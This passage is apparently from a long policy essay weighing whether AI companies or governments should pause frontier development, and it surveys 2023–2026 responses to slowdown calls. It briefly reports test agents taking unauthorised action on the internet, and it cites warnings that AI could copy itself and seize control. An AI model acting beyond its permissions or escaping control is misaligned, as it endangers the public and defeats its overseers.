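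4. Stopping or quitting now removes those companies and people, so it damages Plan C.
5. The sensible strategy is to work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. SURA gives up the fallback to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubts that it improves them at all.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes how Plan C is supposed to work. Careful companies widen their lead over careless ones for as long as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

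If a company is six months ahead of its rivals and stops for six months now, it will use up its lead and have no spare time when its models become truly dangerous, unless its rivals stop too.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some mixture of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that these are important arguments for SURA but not the only ones, so it could still be a good idea even if all four were false.

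### A pause that can end

Irving objects that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. Its researchers move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs, and the company resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop.

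The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. Irving thinks this is much easier than finding a definition that works for every company. The company could then offer to adapt and strengthen its definition as others joined.

It is only partly fair to say that Alexander attacked a weak version, because some people hold a view very close to it. Häggström, for example, wants the laboratories to stop for as long as the danger lasts, whatever their competitors do. But Irving is right that Alexander's main argument is much weaker against a pause that may last only a few months.

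RogerDearnaley, in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), uses a numerical example to argue for staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, because it would double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

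The calculation changes if others might follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint pause would cut the risk to 10%, and that others join with probability *x*. The risk after stopping is then 10% × *x* + 40% × (1 − *x*), which is below 20% if *x* is more than two-thirds. That threshold is high, but it applies only if the careful company never restarts and would certainly have won the race by carrying on. The table relaxes both assumptions, and in it a failed pause reduces the company's chance of finishing first by a fifth.

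| Careful company's chance of finishing first if it carries on | Chance of others following that would justify stopping for good | Chance that would justify pausing, then resuming if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 25% | 17% | 4% |

When several companies have made similar progress, none can be sure of finishing first, so the lower rows are more realistic. In those rows, even a small chance that others will also pause justifies a pause that can end.

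The answer also depends on how much safer the careful company is. Someone who puts the risk at 90% with the careful company and 95% with the others should want the careful company to stop for good if there is more than about a 6% chance that the others will follow. This is why people who think alignment is nearly hopeless find SURA much more attractive than Alexander does.

Irving disputes that a company's promise to stop if others do is easier to obtain than a pause, even though the company gives up nothing until its rivals act. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do.

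For example, after Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A rival that had promised to match a genuine pause could easily have decided that this wasn't one. Companies have responded more readily to plain evidence. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted some training after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

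Irving's own proposal has a milder form of the same problem. Before resuming, the company would have to judge whether others had also paused, and commercial pressure would push it towards deciding that they hadn't. The pause would probably end too soon, though it would still have had few downsides.

### Countries have more time to spend

Lifland has a similar plan for the United States, which would pause first and resume only if talks with China failed. He thinks the pause would show China that the government was serious. If American companies had to resume, they would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

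A country could stop for longer than a single company before its rivals caught up. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic alone stopped for three months, it would lose ground first to other American companies. If the US government stopped them all, they could use their longer lead over China.

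Amodei's main geopolitical reason for not pausing is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a better argument against a long stop by the United States than against a short one by Anthropic. Anyone opposing a short stop by Anthropic has to argue instead that OpenAI, Google or another American company would be more dangerous in the lead than Anthropic.

### Whether helping one plan hurts the other

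Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely and that people should prepare for its failure. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what each person or group should do. He thinks the world as a whole should pursue both plans, but a campaigner or a researcher may do more good by working on only one.

Mowshowitz also thinks that most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. If every careful company closed, Plan C would fail. The effect of one company pausing, or of some researchers leaving, is much less clear. He expects reasonable steps to help even Plan C on balance, but he is not certain. He says that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously have an effect, and a more alarmed public makes it easier for governments to reach an agreement.

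The best recent example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who announced on 9 September that he had left because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier companies. Losing one researcher can hardly have affected Anthropic's lead. The gain for Plan A is harder to measure, since the chief executives' statements also drew attention, and attention does not always lead to laws. The calculation would be different if a hundred safety researchers left one company together, because the people who stayed would probably be less worried about the risks.

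Mowshowitz's other complaint is that a careful company at the front speeds up everybody else. In his reply to Amodei's second essay, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a "Race to the Top" on safety, and that this draws other companies into both races. Amodei admits that leading has this effect, and says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could therefore drop back a little and keep much of its influence over other companies' practices, but it could not then carry out Plan C, which depends on the time that being in the lead provides.

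### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as an open attempt to dominate the world with AI. He compares it with a boastful post by an American technology entrepreneur. The tone is very different, but in both cases people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they, as the good side, should therefore build it before the bad side does.

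His standard is a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He takes it partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one, Alexander preferred "asymmetric" weapons such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, to symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone.

Plan C does badly by this standard. Suppose three companies, one of them Chinese, each believe they are the careful one, and each speeds up to widen its lead. If they speed up equally, the gaps between them stay the same and dangerous AI arrives sooner. None of them will want to pause then, because each sees the others as careless rivals. Buterin blames a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who in his view used to look for large coalitions and now trust only small ones. He says he has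 only medium confidence in any of this.

"The same thing" is too strong, since people who favour Plan C would rather have a global pause and intend to stop before the end. But until they stop, a Chinese official would see an American company building powerful AI as fast as it can. The official cannot check their intention and will probably respond as if it did not exist.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X (formerly Twitter). Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit both sides. His first choice is a pause among governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that these companies might fail to arrange one. He denies that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out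 halfway through a race. Nor would he ask Ukraine to surrender, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible, but he stays on it so that bad people do not dominate public discussion.

Pace replies with analogies of his own:

- The Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, and promises to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government breaks up the cartels' plot, should it reward the citizens or arrest them?
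- Firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough to threaten this and seize power, so another races to be able to make the threat first.
- A new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to make safe once everyone has joined.
- A company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one. It argues that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

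Pace's comparisons are better in one important way, because they reflect the risk that the careful company's own AI might kill everyone. Neither a vote for the Democrats nor the Ukrainian army carries that risk. But in Pace's first two examples, the reader controls a government that could stop both sides, and Alexander also wants governments to stop everyone. The two men disagree about what a company or an employee should do while governments are not acting, and only Pace's last example addresses that.

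Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help build something that might kill everyone would conclude from the last example that the employee should quit. Mowshowitz says he does not generally judge actions by fixed moral rules, but he finds this one hard to dismiss. Someone who judges actions by their results would need to know how much safer "slightly smarter about safety" is, which can't be worked out from analogies.

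### Whether a company would stop at the last moment

Plan C requires a company to stop when its models are about to become more valuable than ever. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has promised to stop if the company ever lost faith in building AI safely. Plan C needs a stronger commitment, because a company could believe that safe AI was possible and still need six months to achieve it. Amodei also rejects the idea that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for the leading role in Plan C, but Amodei does not describe its strategy in those terms.

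MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts that developers would use their lead to pause when the time came. If they continued, they might kill everyone. If they paused, they would certainly reduce their profits, and somebody else might kill everyone anyway. He cannot imagine them judging the risk rationally under so much pressure to believe that continuing was safe. A commenter wondered how a stock-market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing.

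Some evidence points the other way. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to do what it thought right. It postponed its latest training run to improve the alignment of the next model and the security of its weights, and he says that no incident forced it to. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are to each other. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

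The postponement makes Amodei's promise somewhat more believable, but Plan C would require a much harder decision. Six weeks is a fraction of the lead, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and improving its methods throughout. Plan C would take most or all of the lead, at a time when a competitor might be about to build superintelligence. Several careful companies would also have to do this together, each trusting the others to have stopped.

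### Pausing now or later

The main case for waiting is the "safety windfall" that Bostrom expects when developers first have a system capable of AGI. Dickens thinks a pause at that point would be harder to bring about. He gives four reasons for pausing before developers reach human-level AI, by which he means roughly AGI:

- Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause harder.
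- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and would probably help capability research more. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure, and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results.
- Secret work would be harder to catch. If research that once took a team of PhDs needed only one person in a garage with the latest model, inspectors would have far more places to look.
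- AI of this kind would change society so much that plans made beforehand might no longer work.

Dickens also gives a reason to expect the opposite. The public already dislikes AI and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs, and that anger might outweigh the influence of the money opposing a pause. He hopes it would, but doesn't think this is a reason to wait. He also concedes that pausing "as soon as possible" may mean pausing at human-level AI, because governments may not be ready to act before then.

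These reasons are compatible with Bostrom's, because Dickens is mostly concerned with whether people could start and enforce a pause, and Bostrom with what they would gain from one. A late pause may well be worth more per month but less likely to happen. A company could also try both, pausing for a few weeks now to see whether anyone joined and keeping most of its lead for a later pause. If nobody joined, it would have a few weeks less for the later pause.

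### The facts that would decide it

Lifland and his colleagues, who want many years of slowdown, say that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". If they are right, Plan C leaves a high risk even if everyone carries it out perfectly, and the lead would be worth giving up for any reasonable chance of an agreement. But if researchers needed only six months with the right model, the same lead would be extremely valuable, and Alexander's case for protecting it would be strong.

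How much safety work the leader can do during a late pause depends on how much AI speeds up each side's research. Suppose the nearest careless rival is six months behind at today's speed of research. If AI makes the rival's capability research *c* times as fast, the rival catches up in 6/*c* months. If AI makes the leader's safety research *s* times as fast, the leader can do the equivalent of 6 × *s*/*c* months of today's safety work before then.

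| When the leader pauses | Speed-up of rival's capability research (*c*) | Speed-up of leader's safety research (*s*) | Months until rival catches up | Safety work done, in today's months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Later | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Later | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Later | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Waiting is better than pausing now only if the leader's AI helps safety research more than the rival's AI helps capability research. The leader would have the better models, which favours waiting, and might also have used them to extend its lead in the meantime. Dickens's point about measurable tasks favours pausing now. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, *s* or *c*.

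Researchers would also need to know what to do with the months they gained. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A team without a plan could easily use up a three-month pause looking for one.

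Whether others would follow is the easiest of these unknowns to test. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic are little evidence of this, because each company was reacting to what its own agents had done. Irving's version of a pause would be a much better test if the leading company announced what it had stopped, when it would resume, and what its rivals would have to do for it to stay stopped. If its rivals ignored the pause, the company would lose some weeks of its lead, and everyone would have a better idea of whether Plan A was possible.

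## What companies and governments did when asked to slow down

No leading company has yet run the test that Irving proposes. The closest evidence we have is how companies and governments have responded since March 2023, when campaigners first asked every frontier company to stop training stronger models.

### The 2023 letter

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but did not say who would verify it or how. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

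The six months ran from 22 March to 22 September 2023. In that time:

- Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told a Senate committee that it had no plans to start within six months. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail.
- Google announced in May that it was training a model called Gemini. In December it said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported.
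- Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 the same month.
- Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. He had registered it about two weeks before the date on the letter.

The open letter asked AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Google broke this limit, but Anthropic and Meta did not clearly do so, because Claude 2 and Llama 2 were generally weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI may have complied unintentionally, since Altman never said that the letter had affected the company's plans.

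No government imposed a moratorium. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release, but they accepted no limit on training. The only real stoppage was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April over privacy. OpenAI restored the service after making changes. The order from a single regulator had a more visible effect on the company than the request from 30,000 people.

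This is good evidence that an open letter will not stop an industry. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies would keep to an agreement, because nobody had offered them one. A company that paused could not have known whether its competitors had done the same, and would have fallen behind if they had not. Musk's case also suggests that signing a letter does not reliably predict what the signatory will do.

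Companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. In principle this was a conditional halt, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and the promise had no legal force.

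### September 2026

By the summer of 2026, much of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. The employees' July statement had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

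When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, he warned that the industry had not absorbed what Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, calls the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Hours earlier Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

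Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

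This was a large change from 2023, when Musk was the only head of a leading company who had backed a pause. But the heads were now agreeing to something milder than a pause, and most had not said what they would do differently. Three days later, Leicht said he had still heard little substantive response to Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry. He thought companies would first have to agree on what counts as "paced" development, for example a limit on capabilities or on the share of compute used for research. They would then need a way to check compliance, and the government would have to allow the arrangement and make it binding on companies that refused.

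President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down within a day. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep that lead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day, in a phone call in front of a conference audience, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the fear of AI was "a hoax". He wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used for AI, also opposed slowing down. His advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

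### The antitrust waiver

Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver, a legal exemption that would let competitors discuss how to slow down together. American companies need one because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If three car makers agreed to release fewer new models, customers could sue them, and a court might treat an agreement to release AI models more slowly the same way.

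David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, refused to support the waiver. In a post on 13 September he told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he told Bloomberg the next day that making safe products was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with the government over it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks opposed a system of government approval and wanted the threat of lawsuits over dangerous products to discipline the companies.

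Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law. But his answer works only if each company's own liability is a strong enough reason to do so. A company that expects its rivals to carry on may lose more from falling behind than it expects to pay in damages, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Sacks was discussing the danger of a cyberattack, for which liability is a better answer.

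A week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit does not prove that any agreement existed, but it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against making one. If the companies fail to coordinate in the coming months, either unwillingness or legal risk could explain it.

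### Congress, China and Europe

US House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they built, but he also wanted to stay ahead of China. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

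Qi's article presents the dispute between Washington and the companies as a disagreement over how to contain China. It quotes an expert, Ma Jihua, who argued that the leaders in a race want everyone else to slow down once staying ahead gets harder. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down." China's Foreign Ministry had been more diplomatic on 14 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive AI development.

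Ma had some reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic's head of public policy repeated the demand when she announced the company's proposals for legislation. A Chinese official who read all of this would see that Amodei and Anthropic were asking American companies to slow down slightly and the US government to slow China down much more. Ma's prediction was too sweeping, since Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks, but a delay that short would be unlikely to change his mind.

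Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments said halting AI was not an option. But European law is stricter than American federal law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order them to withdraw a model. From 9 December 2026, new rules will make companies strictly liable for damage from defective software, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. None of these rules limits how fast a company may improve its models.

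### The reasons for refusing

A government that would sign a verified agreement might refuse an unverified one, because it could end up the only party to stop. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She recommends a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust.

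A government's refusal to slow down without verification is, by itself, weak evidence that it would reject a verified agreement. Suppose someone believed, before September, that a government had a 30% chance of being willing to sign a verified agreement, and that a willing government would refuse an unverified slowdown 90% of the time, while an unwilling one always would. After the refusal, the chance that the government is willing is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.70), or about 28%, only two percentage points lower than before.

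The reasons people gave for refusing are more informative, because verification would answer some of them and not others.

| Who refused | Reason given | Would verification answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The United States is ahead, and the dangers are a hoax | No |
| Sacks | Companies can slow down alone and should not ask for legal favours | No, because he objects to the favours |
| Johnson | China would take the lead | Largely, if China also stopped |
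| Chinese state media | The aim is to contain China | Only partly, since the terms would matter too |

Trump's reasons are the hardest to answer. In the earlier payoff example, two equal rivals both prefer halting together to racing together, but a government that expects to win may prefer to race. If it sees no danger, it prefers a race to a perfectly verified halt when it thinks its chance of winning is above 53%. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, that threshold rises to 67%. Above a risk of about 6.4%, it should prefer the halt even if it is certain to win. Inspections would therefore do little to persuade an American president who believes both that the country is far ahead and that the danger is imaginary. He would first have to change his mind about one or the other.

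After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. The remark about openness counts for more than his earlier refusals, since inspectors could not work unless each country opened its data centres to some extent. It might still be a bargaining position. If a willing government would say such a thing half the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time, the 28% estimate would fall to about 18%.

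These numbers are illustrative and apply only to the people now in charge. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and several possible candidates had published proposals on AI by late September.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. It also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but Amodei says that current models can already deceive people, so a strict reading could cover systems that companies are selling today.

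After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system, and get its approval before releasing one. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. ABC News reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

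The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards an international ban. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. He disagreed, saying that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. That is a fair criticism of voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the worry about China. A better answer would be that the pause could begin during the talks, as Lifland suggests, and end if they failed, but the bill has no such condition.

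The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The hotline and the White House Accord

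On 26 September, at the end of the Washington summit, the United States and China announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI and a dialogue on AI planned for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

Specialists had predicted almost exactly this. Five days earlier, in *AI Safety* (2026), by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues at the Center for European Policy Analysis, Kevin Allison had said that the best possible result was a working group, a hotline or a framework for further talks. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. It could also help later negotiators, since officials who have handled a few incidents together will know whom to call and what the other side is willing to disclose. But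 it does not oblige either country to slow development.

Elly Rostoum, another contributor, recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other. If that deal ever had any force, she said, it had almost none now. That is a discouraging precedent for an agreement about software that neither side can easily inspect.

Three days after the summit, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every kind, and an executive order of the same day requires federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

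On 3 December the White House set deadlines for those commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The plan is close to Sacks's position in September, when he said he could accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

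| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads' support for pacing | Public statements | Nothing in law |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not law | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| US–China incident channel | Announced on 26 September | Communicate about incidents and discuss risks |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September | Voluntary commitments only |
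| Dates under the Accord | Due on 31 December and 31 January | Six companies to set up safety teams, hire auditors and adopt internal controls, on a voluntary basis |

None of these measures would halt or even slow AI development. But the auditors might provide part of the second item on Leicht's list, a way to check what companies are doing. An auditor who already knows a company's records could check its use of compute if a law or agreement ever set a limit. How useful this will be depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

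The government can also act quickly. In June, it used export-control law to take Anthropic's best models off the market, because the United States had no law written for AI. Trump therefore refused in September by choice, not because his administration was unable to act.

### Public opinion

Americans favour a slower pace much more than their government does. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports that a majority of every political party, age group and gender said "too fast".

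The two organisations normally question members of a panel online or by phone. NORC recruits the panel from randomly chosen home addresses, which is a better method than letting volunteers sign up. With about 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone would be about 3 percentage points either way, far too little to change the result.

The wording is a bigger limitation. Someone who says "too fast" may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or cyberattacks, and might be satisfied with a modest slowdown or with better rules. Other polls come closer to asking about a halt:

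- In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults online about a pause like the one in the open letter. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.
- In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for this position, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

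The three questions are too different to show a trend. Taken together, though, it is fairly safe to conclude from them that most Americans would accept a slower pace and many would accept a halt to superintelligence. They are weaker evidence of what people would give up for a slowdown or a halt. None of the questions mentioned China or the drawbacks of a slowdown, and support would probably fall if a campaign against a pause made people think about either.

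The Chinese public seems to view AI much more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 online survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country, and people there may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. Still, Chinese leaders are unlikely to face the kind of public pressure to slow down that members of Congress faced before the midterm elections.

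### What China's government says it wants

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030, in areas such as manufacturing, medicine and public services. Neither plan makes superintelligence a goal.

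The main evidence that China's government has adopted AGI as a goal is an April 2023 statement in which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for more attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the Politburo also told officials to guard against risks. Both points fit the judgement of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a secret military programme would not appear in a published plan, and the companies pursuing AGI do not need the government to adopt their goal.

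Chinese documents also describe the danger of losing control. In a September 2024 safety framework, the country's cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Emily Otto, another of the specialists in *AI Safety*, thinks the two countries have most in common on the control problem, since either would desperately try to stop a self-improving AI that was escaping control. Allison is more pessimistic. He says the two governments mean different things by "risk", and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. The two views are compatible, because an uncontrollable AI would also threaten the Party.

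China's international proposals support human control of AI but oppose anything that might hold the country back. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for people to keep AI under control at all times and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to share the technology and coordinate rules. None of these proposals offers to limit frontier training, although a limit that applied equally to everyone would be compatible with them.

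The United States and China have agreed on one narrow restriction. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). They set up no inspections, and neither government gave up much, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

Comparisons with the Cold War may make a larger agreement harder. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes a conversation from meetings with Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in 2026. The columnist noted that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviet side. American writers tend to cite the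 nuclear treaties that followed as a success, but an official in Beijing may remember that the Soviet Union later collapsed.

Singer, writing with Leicht, expects the Chinese position to change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He thinks the rejection in September probably reflected the state of relations between the two countries more than a permanent stance. Encouragingly, Chinese and Western researchers are already working together on inspection. In November, a joint group including Shih and Song published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check and the limits of such checks. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but negotiators would need this work if the politics changed.

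### A threat to bring about a deal

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want the United States to give China a stronger reason to agree to a pacing deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that because China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage one that binds both countries.

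Whatever form the threat took, it would work like the penalties for cheating in the payoff example. At 2% risk, it would have to lower China's payoff from racing alone by at least 48, and the United States would still need verification to know when to carry it out.

China could also retaliate. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and American officials were still trying to get supplies back to normal at the September summit. If throttling meant tighter controls on chip exports, for example, China might restrict rare earths again, so carrying out the threat could hurt the United States. China's ability to retaliate would help in one respect, because a mutual deal has to restrain the United States too, and China could use rare earths to punish American cheating. But both countries also restrict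 exports in many other disputes, so either might take an ordinary trade dispute as a sign that the AI deal was collapsing.

In the autumn of 2026 the two governments were trying to reduce this kind of conflict. At the summit they extended their trade truce by two months and confirmed a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Salib's proposal also requires a deal that does not leave China in second place, so the United States would have to give up its aim of keeping the lead. Trump ruled that out the same week.

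## How fast the ability to build advanced AI spreads

A deal between the United States and China would bind the two countries that lead in AI today. According to premise 5 of the delay argument, others will later be able to build advanced AI too, because the cost keeps falling. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centres would then have to watch universities, small companies and eventually people's homes. The timing depends largely on how fast the compute needed for training falls, and published estimates range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

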